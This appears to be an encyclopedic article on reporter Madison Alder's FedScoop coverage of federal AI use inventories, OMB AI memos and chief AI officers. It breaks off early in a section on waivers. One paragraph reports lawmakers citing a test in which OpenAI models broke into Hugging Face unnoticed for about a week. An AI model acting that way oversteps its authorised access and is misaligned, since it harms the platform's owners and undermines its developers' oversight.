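# Madison Alder's FedScoop reporting on federal AI policy and the AI Safety Institute

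## Madison Alder, FedScoop and the federal AI rules she covers

Madison Alder is an American journalist in Washington, D.C., who reports for FedScoop, a trade news site about the technology the federal government buys and builds. Since 2023 she has covered how federal agencies count their uses of artificial intelligence, what rules the White House sets for those uses, and how the government's AI Safety Institute tests private companies' models. She works mostly from documents, including the lists of AI uses that agencies post each year, memos from the White House budget office, letters, solicitations, and budget requests.

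Alder came to FedScoop from legal news. She studied journalism at Arizona State University, with a minor in political science and a certificate in socio-legal studies, and interned at The Arizona Republic and Bloomberg. According to Talking Biz News, a site that covers the business press, she started in July 2017 at Bloomberg Law, where she covered employee benefits, then health care, then the federal judiciary. Roush's *FedScoop hires Bloomberg Industry's Alder to cover tech* reports that she broke news about judicial nominations on the courts beat and, in early 2021, was the first journalist to reveal details of a cyberattack on the federal court system.

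Alder moved to FedScoop in 2023. According to her biography on the site, she tracks government uses of AI and changes in federal contracting, with a broader interest in health, law and data.

Her stories from September 2026 illustrate the range of her beat. Alder's *Top CMS tech official says agency is shifting focus from AI usage* (2026) reports that Patrick Newbold, chief information officer of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, was pleased that roughly 80% of staff use AI but doubted that the figure mattered. Alder's *Websites 'in jeopardy' amid U.S. Web Design System takeover, coalition tells GSA* (2026) covers a dispute over a shared design system for federal websites. Administration officials had changed the system's leadership, brought in AI tools and shut out members of its open-source community, and a coalition wrote to the General Services Administration to object. A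 day later, Will and Alder (2026), citing several unnamed sources, broke the news in *EPA CIO Carter Farmer picked to be the new federal CIO* that the White House had chosen Farmer to replace Greg Barbaccia, who had left in August, as its top technology official.

### The outlet and its market

FedScoop belongs to Scoop News Group, a Washington company that also publishes AIScoop, DefenseScoop, CyberScoop, StateScoop and EdScoop. Its readers are largely agency technology officials, the contractors who sell to them, and the policy staff who work around both groups. According to the publisher's advertisement for a new reporter, reprinted in *FedScoop seeks a tech and government reporter* (Roush, 2025), the daily newsletter has more than 100,000 subscribers and the federal technology market is worth more than $100 billion. The advertised job ranges from writing short news items to long investigations,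 and includes moderating panels at the company's events.

Unlike a general newspaper, FedScoop covers one market for the people who work in it. Its publisher, Scoop News Group, earns money from that market by selling advertising, event sponsorship and custom content. It invites companies to "meet your customers and prospects where they are" by promoting themselves on its news sites. Those customers are largely the officials its reporters write about. When the company launched DefenseScoop in 2022, its founder and chief executive, Goldy Kamali, said in the announcement that it had "long-standing friendships and relationships" with defense leaders and had given them a platform at countless events.

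FedScoop runs an annual awards program, the FedScoop 50, which honors people in and around federal technology. Alder was one of six staff members who contributed to the 2023 list. *FedScoop 50 2023*, by Alder, Bracken and colleagues, lists Kiran Ahuja as a winner in the federal executive of the year category. At the time, Ahuja was director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, which Alder has written about regularly since.

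Readers should probably discount FedScoop's coverage somewhat for this, though its position also has advantages. A vendor who misreads a White House memo can lose a contract, and an official who misreads it can miss a deadline, so this audience needs precise coverage. A trade site can also give a whole story to one agency's compliance plan, which a newspaper editor would almost certainly turn down. Closeness to officials brings reporters tips and quick replies, but it also gives them reasons to stay on good terms with those officials, and their stories tend to quote the people who run programs rather than the people affected by them. Still, Alder's best-known work, an award-winning investigation of agency AI inventories, was unflattering to the agencies it covered.

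### Orders, memos and agreements

Federal AI policy comes in several legal forms, which differ in who has to follow a rule and how easily it can disappear. FedScoop's regular readers know these forms well enough that a story need not explain them, but newcomers need to know the differences.

An executive order is a signed instruction from the president to the executive branch. It doesn't need a vote in Congress, but in issuing one the president can only use powers granted by the Constitution or an existing statute. A later president can revoke it by signing another order.

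The memo, which ranks below the order, comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that assembles the president's budget and issues binding instructions to federal agencies. OMB staff turn an order's aims into tasks with deadlines and a responsible official. The memos are numbered by fiscal year, so M-24-10 is the tenth of fiscal year 2024. The federal chief information officer, the post in the Will and Alder story, works within OMB, so a new name in that post is news to FedScoop's readers. An OMB memo binds agencies but affects companies only indirectly, when an agency writes the requirements into a contract.

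Many of these duties fall on the "CFO Act agencies", the roughly two dozen largest federal agencies. The term comes from the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990. They include the cabinet departments and bodies such as NASA, the Environmental Protection Agency and OPM.

A voluntary agreement is much weaker. An AI company agrees to do something, such as let government staff test a model, and the government agrees to terms in return. Neither side can force the other to sign, and a company that withdraws ordinarily faces no fine. The AI Safety Institute has relied on such agreements for access to companies' models.

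### The chain of rules, 2020 to 2025

Five steps make up the sequence behind most of Alder's AI coverage.

In December 2020, President Trump signed Executive Order 13960. It set principles for how civilian agencies use AI and required each agency to publish an AI use case inventory, a yearly list of how it uses or plans to use AI. Congress wrote an inventory requirement into statute two years later.

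President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It set reporting duties for the developers of the most powerful AI models, gave instructions to federal agencies, and directed OMB to write rules for the government's own use of AI.

OMB issued those rules in March 2024 as M-24-10. Each agency had to name a chief AI officer to promote AI and manage its risks. Agencies also had to apply extra safeguards to uses that OMB classed as "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting".

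On January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. M-24-10, the OMB memo issued under that order, remained in effect for about ten more weeks. The memo was also based on statutes, and Trump had left his own 2020 order in place. Three days after the revocation, he signed another order giving OMB 60 days to revise the memo.

OMB published the replacement, M-25-21, in April 2025. The new memo kept the chief AI officers and the inventories and merged the two Biden-era risk labels into one, "high-impact AI".

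The oldest of these rules therefore outlasted the most ambitious one. The inventories continued under Trump, so a reporter who had learned to read them under Biden could use them to compare the two administrations.

### How she works

Alder's usual method in the inventory stories is simple but slow. She reads what agencies publish, compares it with what the rule requires, asks the agencies about the gaps, and reports which ones did not answer. The rule gives her a standard, so she does not have to judge for herself how much an agency should disclose where OMB has already set the requirement.

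Alder's *OPM launches beta AI chatbot for federal workforce data* (October 9, 2026) shows most of her reporting routine on a small scale. Two days earlier, OPM had released a chatbot that answers questions about the federal workforce in plain English. Alder photographed it open on a screen and emailed questions to the agency's chief information officer, Adam Starr. She used his replies to explain how it works. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, translates the user's question into SQL, a standard language for querying databases, and the system runs that query on OPM's personnel records. The user can open a menu under each answer to read the exact query and check the translation, the step where a language model is most likely to go wrong.

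Starr told Alder that the chatbot could not yet combine different data tables, and that it left out figures on administrative leave and recruitment because OPM does not publish them as individual records. Two outside specialists, Gabe Menchaca and Abigail Haddad, praised the tool. Menchaca had worked on workforce policy in the Biden White House, and Haddad, a data scientist, had helped test the chatbot and had seen it improve. Bernhard Kluger, an OPM official under President Obama, was more critical. He pointed out that the chatbot could not show how many probationary employees the government dismissed in 2025. That gap is awkward because the administration had used the category, which covers new and newly promoted staff, for mass dismissals. Alder added that the data website behind the chatbot had launched without race and ethnicity data.

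No rule required OPM to build a chatbot, so the standard here came from former officials and the agency's own stated aims. The comparison with a rule is clearer in Alder's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), from late August. In the memo, OPM advised that AI tools supporting the evaluation of job applicants, or quality checks before a job offer, probably don't count as high-impact AI, the category in M-25-21 that requires closer risk management. The label determines whether an agency must apply the extra safeguards before it uses software to help sort applicants for a government job.

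FedScoop tells readers when its questions go unanswered. FedScoop's *Federal courts exploring breach and attack simulation for cyber threats* began with an online notice from the courts' administrative office seeking information about software that simulates cyberattacks. The story also cited budget documents in which the judiciary reported that its defenses had stopped about 600 million "harmful events" in 2022, up from 43 million in 2020. It ended by stating that the office did not immediately have more details. Such a statement proves little by itself, since officials miss deadlines for mundane reasons, but it shows readers that the reporter asked and where the public record ends.

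### Reporting on AI risk

Alder writes news and does not argue a position on how dangerous AI is, but she does cover the subject, most directly in *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026), from September 16. Seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House of Representatives had written to House leaders asking for immediate work on AI oversight, security and transparency. They cited recent incidents disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, including one in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. According to the letter, OpenAI did not learn of the break-in for about a week. The lawmakers objected to relying on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern", which is the weakness of any system that lets companies decide what to disclose.

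Alder attributes the alarm in the story to the people she quotes. She uses the same verb for both sides, reporting that a former Anthropic researcher "claimed" AI developers were gambling with people's lives and that President Trump "claimed" fears about AI were a "hoax". She introduces the contrast between Trump's denial and the bipartisan activity in Congress with the word "notably", which a reader could take as mild skepticism about his denial. But she doesn't estimate the danger or endorse any of the dozens of bills that the lawmakers mentioned. She also reports that the House was about to leave for a recess lasting through the midterm elections, a day early because Speaker Mike Johnson had canceled Thursday's votes.

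## How many ways the government uses AI: reporting on agency inventories

Federal agencies have to disclose their uses of AI, and many did it badly in the first years. Alder and her FedScoop colleague Rebecca Heilweil documented the problems in a series of stories in 2023. The central story, *The government is struggling to track its AI. And that's a problem*, came out in early August, a little over a year after agencies began posting inventories under Executive Order 13960.

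For that story, FedScoop compared the CFO Act agencies' lists with one another, which showed how differently agencies had interpreted the same instructions. It also compared the lists with what agencies had disclosed in announcements, presentations and older reports, and asked the agencies about the differences. This check could only catch uses that an agency had already mentioned in public, so there were probably more omissions than the reporters found.

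### The 2023 series

The inventories had no common format. The Commerce Department gave contact details for its uses, and the US Agency for International Development noted when a use began and whether a contractor did the work. The State Department and the Social Security Administration gave little more than a name, a summary and the responsible office. The inventories also had no public deadline, so nobody outside government could tell which agencies were late. The Chief Information Officers Council, the group of agency technology chiefs that wrote the instructions, had told agencies to share their first lists with each other by March 22, 2022, but its 2023 guidance gave no date.

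The missing entries were more serious. The Transportation Security Administration listed only a tool for assessing COVID-19 risk at airports and left out its facial recognition program, which was probably its most controversial use of AI. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) maintained that it did not use AI. FedScoop found a February 2020 report that described a prototype chatbot at the department, and a December 2020 report on HUD's plans to add AI chatbots at the Federal Housing Administration. This evidence is weaker than in the airport case, because HUD could easily have abandoned a prototype in three years, but the department did not respond to the reporters' questions.

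The Small Business Administration (SBA) also reported finding no AI uses in a document dated May 2023. That same month, it announced that it was using AI to vet loan applications. A spokesperson said the first phase of the agency's search had covered only AI that supported its internal efficiency.

In the oddest case, the Department of Transportation's inventory listed the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) air traffic organization as using ChatGPT to help write code. After Heilweil asked about the entry in July 2023, the department deleted it. The FAA told her that it did not use ChatGPT in any of its systems and that the listing was an "error", she reported in FedScoop's *FAA says it does not use ChatGPT in any systems*. The entry was rather detailed for a mistake, since it gave the tool's time in production as less than a year. Perhaps a few programmers had tried the chatbot and someone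 recorded it as an agency project, but the FAA's statement did not explain how the error arose.

Stanford researchers warned about problems with the inventories before FedScoop did, and FedScoop's stories credit them. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) describes a late 2022 search of public sources covering up to 220 agencies. Nearly half had published no inventory, including some that demonstrably used machine learning. The researchers blamed a shortage of expertise and staff, made worse by vague instructions. They mainly asked whether agencies had complied at all, while FedScoop's reporters spent more time on what the inventories contained. The reporters could also ask an agency's press office about a missing entry, though the office might decline to explain it.

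### The audit

In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a more thorough review of the inventories. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covered 23 civilian CFO Act agencies and drew on the inventories they had sent to OMB, including uses that were not public. Twenty agencies had submitted an inventory, listing about 1,200 uses in total. Only five gave comprehensive information for every use. The other 15 had gaps or errors, such as entries that did not show whether the tool was in development or in operation. Two agencies had listed technology that they later decided was not AI.

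Agencies blamed problems in their AI inventories on staff errors and differing interpretations of the guidance, according to FedScoop's *Most agency AI inventories are ‘not fully comprehensive and accurate,’ GAO reports*. Veterans Affairs officials said that none of the stages on the official template fit their projects and that it had no "other" option.

The audit supports the FedScoop series on format and accuracy. It is less useful on missing uses, because GAO mostly checked whether the entries were complete, so an agency could pass even if it left a use off its list. HUD and the SBA were two of the three agencies that reported having no AI, according to Federal News Network. Later evidence supported FedScoop on the SBA. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the SBA first published an inventory of its AI uses in March 2026, and its officials could not determine why they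 had not published one earlier. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* reports that the agency had used machine learning since at least 2021 to look for fraud in pandemic loans.

FedScoop pointed out that GAO's audit counted 375 public uses of AI at NASA, while the consolidated list the White House put online in October 2023 had only 33. GAO used fiscal 2022 inventories, so the two figures may describe different years, but NASA is unlikely to have dropped more than nine-tenths of its AI uses in between. A likelier explanation is that the larger count included research projects. The guidance told agencies to leave out AI used within research and development, but GAO found that nine agencies had included some.

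### An award, and a claim of influence

FedScoop's 2023 coverage won a regional silver award at the Azbee Awards, a competition for business and trade publications. The entry, Azbee Awards' *Government’s adoption of AI*, names Alder, Heilweil and Caroline Nihill, and credits Alder and Heilweil with the stories on the "messy state" of the inventories. It also claims that the White House offered FedScoop an exclusive interview because the publication had "turned up the heat". FedScoop wrote the entry for the judges, so it had reason to present its work favorably.

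In November 2023 Conrad Stosz, who directed AI policy in the federal chief information officer's office, discussed the inventories in an interview for FedScoop's *Inventories to be ‘more central part’ of understanding how agencies use AI*. By then OMB had drafted rules to expand them, and Stosz credited conversations with agencies for improvements in the 2023 instructions. Members of Congress were also pressing the White House. A House subcommittee had called the administration "delinquent" in following rules on agencies' use of AI, according to FedScoop's *U.S. government discloses more than 700 AI use cases*. FedScoop's coverage may well have led to the interview, but there is little evidence that it changed the policy.

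To fix the inventories, OMB planned to collect each AI use through a standard form and have agencies post their lists as machine-readable spreadsheets. "We're not going to get it right the first time," Drew Myklegard, the deputy federal chief information officer, said in FedScoop's *White House hopeful ‘more maturity’ of data collection will improve AI inventories* (2024).

### The 2024 count

The first results came in December 2024. Alder reported in FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* (2024) that 37 agencies had listed 1,757 uses of AI, up from 710 in the previous year's consolidated list. Agencies had labeled 227 of them rights- or safety-impacting, which meant they needed extra safeguards, and 145 of those were at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The Department of Health and Human Services had the longest list, with 271 uses.

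The number of reported AI uses rose 147%, from 710 to 1,757, but 710 was a poor baseline. When the White House published the list of 710 uses, FedScoop compared it with its own dataset and found more than 20 disclosed uses missing. GAO had counted 888 public uses a year earlier, from only 20 agencies. Measured from 888, the rise is 98%.

### What agencies have to count

The inventories have never covered all of the government's AI. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) excludes the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, national security systems, and most research and development. Research is included only if the AI already influences decisions about individuals or has an approved path into an agency's operations, and agencies have interpreted that exception differently from one year to the next. Agencies could also withhold a use if disclosing it would conflict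 with law or government-wide policy.

For 2025 the Trump administration added another exception, for everyday commercial software. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) called it "impracticable" to report every use of off-the-shelf products individually. Agencies could instead certify a set of common uses together, unless a use was high-impact. The total is therefore a poor guide to how many federal employees use AI, because a widely used chatbot may add nothing to it while a small pilot project adds one. Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, said in April 2026 that more than three quarters of CFO Act agencies had each given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees.

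The total also includes tools that nobody is using. Agencies list planned uses partly so that they can learn from each other's projects and OMB can see what it is writing rules for. They must also report uses they discontinued within the past year, as FedScoop explained in its SBA story. This seems sensible, because otherwise an outsider could not tell a canceled program from one that an agency had stopped disclosing. GAO's audit found that agencies were running only about 200 of the roughly 1,200 uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that about 9% of the uses in the 2025 inventory had been retired, and that nearly 60% of the uses with a known stage were still in pilots or earlier.

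### Did AI use grow by 105% or 70%?

OMB published the consolidated 2025 inventory in April 2026, with 3,611 uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) calls this a 105% increase. Alder, writing about the same data in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, put the increase at nearly 70%. Both calculations are correct, but they start from different totals for 2024:

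- From 1,757, the rise is (3,611 − 1,757) ÷ 1,757, or about 105%.
- From 2,133, the rise is (3,611 − 2,133) ÷ 2,133, or about 69%.

The larger baseline comes from a later version of OMB's page. As of January 23, 2025, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) lists 2,133 uses at 41 agencies, 351 of them rights- or safety-impacting. The increase of 376 since December comes entirely from four agencies that were absent then: the Justice Department with 240 uses, Transportation with 66, Education with 54 and the National Credit Union Administration with 16. All 124 of the additional rights- or safety-impacting uses were at Justice.

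Alder's December figure of 1,757 was therefore accurate when she published it, two days after the agencies' deadline. But it is the wrong baseline for 2025 because it omits the Justice Department's 2024 list, which would then be counted as growth in the following year. By January 2026 she was using 2,133, in FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026) mixed up the two figures. It gives the 2024 total as roughly 2,133 but describes 3,611 as more than double the prior year's total, which is true only if that total is 1,757.

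| Inventory | Total uses | Labeled higher-risk | NASA's uses | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Fiscal 2022, including non-public uses | about 1,200 | no label yet | 390 | GAO |
| 2023 | 710 | no label yet | 33 | FedScoop, FedScoop |
| 2024, as of December 17, 2024 | 1,757 | 227 | 18 | OMB |
| 2024, as of January 23, 2025 | 2,133 | 351 | 18 | OMB |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 445 | 425 | Government Executive |

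### How much of the growth is better reporting?

NASA's reported AI uses rose from 18 to 425 in a year. Spokeswoman Jennifer Dooren told Alder that the agency had started to report research and development uses it had previously left out, and that it had not greatly changed its strategy or its actual use of AI. NASA's additions made science the most common category in the government-wide inventory. Without NASA, the government's total rose from 2,115 to 3,186, or about 51%.

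The Energy Department's figures have also fluctuated. It listed roughly 180 uses in 2023, four times as many as the year before, and attributed the increase to clearer White House guidance, according to FedScoop's *Increase in Energy’s reported AI uses reflects ‘enhanced’ guidance from White House*. Its list fell to 79 in 2024 and rose to 340 in 2025. Without Energy and NASA, the government's growth falls to about 40%, which is probably too low because some of Energy's latest increase may be real.

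Alder asked Valerie Wirtschafter, who had analyzed the inventories for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, whether the growth came from improved reporting or new uses. "It's probably both and also NASA," she replied. There is decent evidence that use did grow. Brookings found that 26 agencies reported more uses than the year before, and Alder found that agencies had increased the number in active operation. The new exception for commercial software probably also held the total down. But nine agencies were reporting for the first time, and their first reports don't show when they began using AI.

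A more exact answer would require following each use from year to year, and the data aren't good enough for that. Some agencies don't keep the required identification numbers for their entries. Brookings matched entries by agency and name instead, and could link just over 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists. The remaining 2025 entries could be new tools, old tools under new names, or tools an agency had used for years but not listed.

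For this reason, the word "disclosed" in Alder's headline matters. FedScoop left it out in its May 2026 story on the SBA, writing that "AI use across the federal government jumped 70%", which the inventories cannot show.

### The FBI's 139 uses

The inventories are also out of date for most of the year. At a conference in 2026, the FBI's chief AI officer, Katie Noyes, said the bureau had 139 approved uses of AI. Its public inventory, posted in January, listed 50. An FBI spokesperson told FedScoop that additional approvals would appear in the next annual inventory (*FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed*, 2026).

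The gap does not prove that the FBI hid anything, because agencies report only once a year and may approve a use before agents start using it. But the public may wait months to learn of a new law enforcement tool, and there were already reasons to doubt the January list. It gave 2025 deployment dates for three facial recognition tools, although the bureau had reportedly used such technology for years, according to FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows*. Hansen's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reported that the Justice Department, the FBI's parent, had described its own inventory as incomplete because it had withheld some information.

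### How little an entry explains

Sanders and Schneier (2026) complain in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* that even a complete and current list might not tell the public much. Bruce Schneier, who writes about computer security, and Nathan Sanders, his co-author on a book about AI and democracy, published the essay in The Guardian in June. They found that agencies typically describe a use in one sentence and rarely write more than a paragraph.

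Some of the inventory's descriptions are alarming. The Federal Bureau of Prisons is developing a system to assess new inmates' "potential for misconduct", and Veterans Affairs is developing one that would listen to calls to its crisis line and estimate the caller's risk of suicide. Sanders and Schneier accept that an agency could run either program responsibly, and note that prisons have used statistics to assign security levels for decades. But they object that readers of the inventory cannot tell a careful program from a reckless one. They prefer Canada's federal directive, which requires a detailed account of risks and benefits for automated systems that make administrative decisions about citizens. They also suggest that anyone who doesn't read FedScoop regularly or watch OMB's account on GitHub, a code-sharing site, probably missed the American inventory.

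Sanders and Schneier are less careful about the total in their essay. They treat the 70% rise as a sign of a massive transfer of decisions from people to machines, and don't mention that more than a quarter of the added entries came from NASA's new reporting. But Alder's reporting supports their point that the entries are thin. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told Alder that Veterans Affairs had explained in its 2024 inventory how it was protecting veterans from inappropriate uses, and that the 2025 version had less of that detail. Friedler said the department might still be taking the same care, but the missing detail gave her "a lot less confidence" that it was.

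## White House rules and the officials who carry them out, from Biden to Trump

Agencies included details about risk in their 2024 inventories because OMB's memo M-24-10 required them to. The memo turned Executive Order 14110 into duties for agencies, and FedScoop covered it from publication to replacement.

### From order to memo

Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023, and OMB published a draft of the memo two days later, so its staff must have been writing it for some time. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) trace much of the memo to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 White House white paper on protecting the public from automated systems. Some sentences about testing appear in both the memo and the Blueprint. Sorelle Friedler, whom Alder interviewed about the Veterans Affairs inventory, helped write the white paper and contributed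 to the memo, so she knows the history well but is not a neutral judge of its importance.

OMB's *AI in Government Memo draft for public review* (2023) already called for chief AI officers and minimum safeguards. The draft required only the Defense Department to publish overall figures on AI uses left out of the inventory. FedScoop's *White House unveils AI governance policy focused on risks, transparency* reported that the final version extended this requirement to other agencies with unlisted uses.

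The final memo came out on March 28, 2024, 150 days after the order. According to Axios' *White House releases AI guidance for agencies* (2024), the White House said agencies had completed every task due by then. GAO later checked 13 of the order's management and hiring tasks due that month and found agencies had fully carried out all of them. Outside researchers had more trouble confirming such claims from public documents.

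### How M-24-10 worked

Young (2024), in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, gave each agency 60 days to name a chief AI officer. Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, let agencies give the job to an existing official, such as the chief information officer, if that person had significant expertise in AI. Within 180 days, each agency also had to publish either a plan for complying with the memo or a statement that it did not use AI and did not expect to.

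Agencies then had to sort their AI uses by risk. "Rights-impacting" AI meant systems with a significant effect on someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to government services. "Safety-impacting" AI meant systems that affected human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. In both cases the AI's output had to be "a principal basis" for a decision or action, so a tool that only sorted a caseworker's files could fall outside both categories.

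OMB also listed uses that it presumed to be risky, including medical devices and law enforcement risk assessments. Only the chief AI officer could decide that a listed use did not meet the definition. The officer needed a documented risk assessment and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days.

Before using AI in either category, an agency had to:

1. write an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, expected benefits, risks and data;
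2. test the tool in conditions close to those of real use;
3. have someone who had not helped develop it review the results.

Once the tool was in use, the agency had to monitor it, review it at least once a year and train the staff who operated it. For rights-impacting AI, the agency also had to check whether the tool performed worse for some demographic groups, consult the people it affected, and notify anyone who received an adverse decision because of it. Where practicable, it had to offer human review and a way to opt out of the AI. FedScoop gave the example of airport travelers, who could refuse the Transportation Security Administration's facial recognition "without any delay or losing their place in line". The agency had left that program out of its early inventory.

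Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to apply these safeguards or stop using the AI. OMB could grant a non-renewable extension of up to one year for a particular use that could not feasibly comply in time. To get one, an agency had to apply before October 15, 2024, justify the delay and explain how it would eventually comply.

An agency's own chief AI officer could waive a requirement for a particular use after finding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The waiver had no fixed end date, but the officer had to report it to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces OMB Policy to Advance Governance* (2024) highlighted another condition, that agencies tell the public about each waiver and justify it.

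Waivers look like the weakest part of this system. The official who decided whether a safeguard got in the way of operations was also responsible for promoting AI in the agency. Publication was the only check that did not depend on OMB, so it matters whether agencies published anything.

### Revocation and replacement

Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 immediately ended its testing and disclosure requirements for AI developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). Agencies still had to follow M-24-10. Three days after the revocation, FedScoop reported, Trump ordered a review of what agencies had done under Biden's order and called for a new AI action plan. The White House then asked the public what to include in the plan.

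Trump initially kept a later Biden order on leasing federal land for data centers, and in April 2025 the Energy Department identified 16 possible sites. Alder included that detail in her story on OMB's new memos. Trump revoked the data center order too that July.

Russell Vought, Trump's OMB director, replaced Biden's AI guidance, M-24-10, on April 3, 2025, with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). He issued a companion memo on buying AI the same day. The White House (2025) presented the two memos as a way to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. Alder was more measured in *Trump White House releases guidance for AI use, acquisition in government*, reporting in her opening sentence that OMB had replaced Biden's guidance while "maintaining some of the same structures".

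Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) also argues that the memos largely reaffirm the earlier strategy. In IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, called them "a refinement and iteration of what was already in place." He advised agencies not to throw out their existing work. Alder updated her story with a comment from him.

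The two texts bear this out, up to a point:

| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer | Required within 60 days | Kept |
| Yearly inventory | Required | Kept |
| Compliance plan | Due in 180 days, then every two years until 2036 | Kept, on the same schedule |
| Risk label | Rights-impacting or safety-impacting | Renamed high-impact |
| Deadline for safeguards | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |
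| Uses that don't comply | Agency must stop | Kept |
| Waivers | Chief AI officer decides | Kept, with the same test |
| Extensions | Up to one year | Dropped |
| Small pilots | No general exemption | Exempt, under conditions |
| Human review and appeal | Required where practicable | Kept, "when appropriate" |
| Notice of an adverse decision | Required for rights-impacting AI | Dropped |
| Opt-out from AI | Required where practicable | Dropped, except "when possible" in exempt pilots |
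| Checks for unequal performance between groups | Required for rights-impacting AI | Dropped as a separate duty |

### What changed for the public

Friedler and Selbst estimate that the memo shrank from about 14,700 words to 9,700, which makes some of the cuts hard to interpret. The Biden memo, M-24-10, had two overlapping sets of safeguards, and merging them would have removed some repetition anyway. But the words "equity" and "bias" disappeared. The Biden memo had also told agencies to reduce disparities that amounted to harmful bias, even if they were legal. Under M-25-21, agencies look for effects that may violate civil rights or privacy law. Another Trump order in 2025 narrowed that category too, by rejecting the doctrine that unequal results alone can make a practice discriminatory.

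The loss of individual notice is probably the most important cut. People can still appeal a decision made with AI when the agency considers an appeal appropriate. But someone who doesn't know that software helped deny their claim will have trouble challenging the software's role.

M-25-21 also made it easier for an agency to decide that a tool on OMB's list is not high-impact. Any "appropriate agency official" can now make that decision by notifying the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB sees the reasoning if it asks. For example, OMB's list includes pre-employment screening, but OPM advised in August 2026 that software for evaluating applicants probably isn't high-impact.

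The two positions are compatible if the software's output is not a principal basis for the hiring decision, but that is hard to judge from outside. A recruiter with a thousand applications may say the ranking is only advisory and still never open the lowest-ranked applications. OMB seems to have anticipated this problem, because M-25-21 allows AI to count as high-impact even when a person oversees the decision.

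M-25-21 also gave agencies more time. They had until April 2026 to document their safeguards, whether or not they had asked for an extension. Under M-24-10, even a use with the longest possible extension had to comply by December 2025.

### Who are the chief AI officers?

Both memos rely heavily on the chief AI officers, but in 2025 it became harder to find out who they were. The government's public list had disappeared, so Alder compiled her own. FedScoop identified 17 officers at the roughly two dozen CFO Act agencies, most of whom also held another post. Several agencies declined to answer or did not reply.

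This information had been public a year earlier, when the White House was publishing names on its AI.gov website. For *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, searched official websites for the officers' names up to October 20, 2024. They found officers at 80 of the 266 agencies they covered, including all 24 CFO Act agencies.

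Some agencies may have had an officer without disclosing the name, so the drop from 24 names to 17 does not show that seven posts were empty. Vought's memo gave agencies 60 days to keep or name an officer and told them to notify OMB of any vacancy. It did not require them to announce the name, so an agency that refused to answer Alder may have followed the memo. Still, it is odd to withhold the name of an official whose job includes maintaining a public inventory.

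FedScoop had already noticed in March 2024 that agencies tended to give the chief AI officer role to their chief information, data and technology officers. The Stanford study found that 89% of the named officers had another major job. About 29% were chief information officers and 15% were chief data officers. Only one agency had hired from outside government. Of the 80 officers, 45 had worked in technology elsewhere, but few of those seemed to have specialized in AI.

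Wang and colleagues question whether officials with two jobs can give AI enough attention. But the arrangement is reasonable. A separate AI officer with no staff could be easy to ignore, while a chief information officer often has a say in which software an agency may run. Young's memo also told agencies to enforce the safeguards through existing approval procedures wherever possible.

There was also little money for staff. About 65% of agencies had not specifically requested funding for AI in their 2025 budgets. Those that had requested money for their chief AI officer's operations asked for $270,000 on average, perhaps enough for one or two people. The Defense Department was an exception, with a proposed budget of $435 million for its Chief Digital and AI Officer.

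### The 2025 plans

M-25-21 required a new round of compliance plans by the end of September 2025. CFO Act agencies also had to publish an AI strategy by then, explaining how they would remove barriers to using AI. FedScoop looked for both documents and found about 20 plans and 14 strategies from 22 agencies. It found neither document for nine large agencies.

Agencies had done better in the previous round, in 2024, when 19 of the 24 CFO Act agencies posted their plans on time and the other five did so within several weeks. FedScoop may have missed a document in 2025, or looked before a late one was posted. But agencies had to post these documents on their own websites, so a reporter on this beat should have been able to find them.

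Agencies described much the same barriers as before. In 2024, 28 of the 42 plans the Stanford researchers read identified barriers, most often a shortage of resources, skilled staff or technical infrastructure. Vought had told agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements", which may help in places but will not provide data scientists or computers.

Even a published plan may contain little about safeguards. Of the 42 plans from 2024, 25 reported work on internal guidance for generative AI, which produces text or images. Only 14 specified safeguards and oversight for it, and nine explained how these would work.

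### Why silence about waivers proves little

No agency in FedScoop's 2025 review said that it had granted a waiver. It would be a mistake to conclude that none had.

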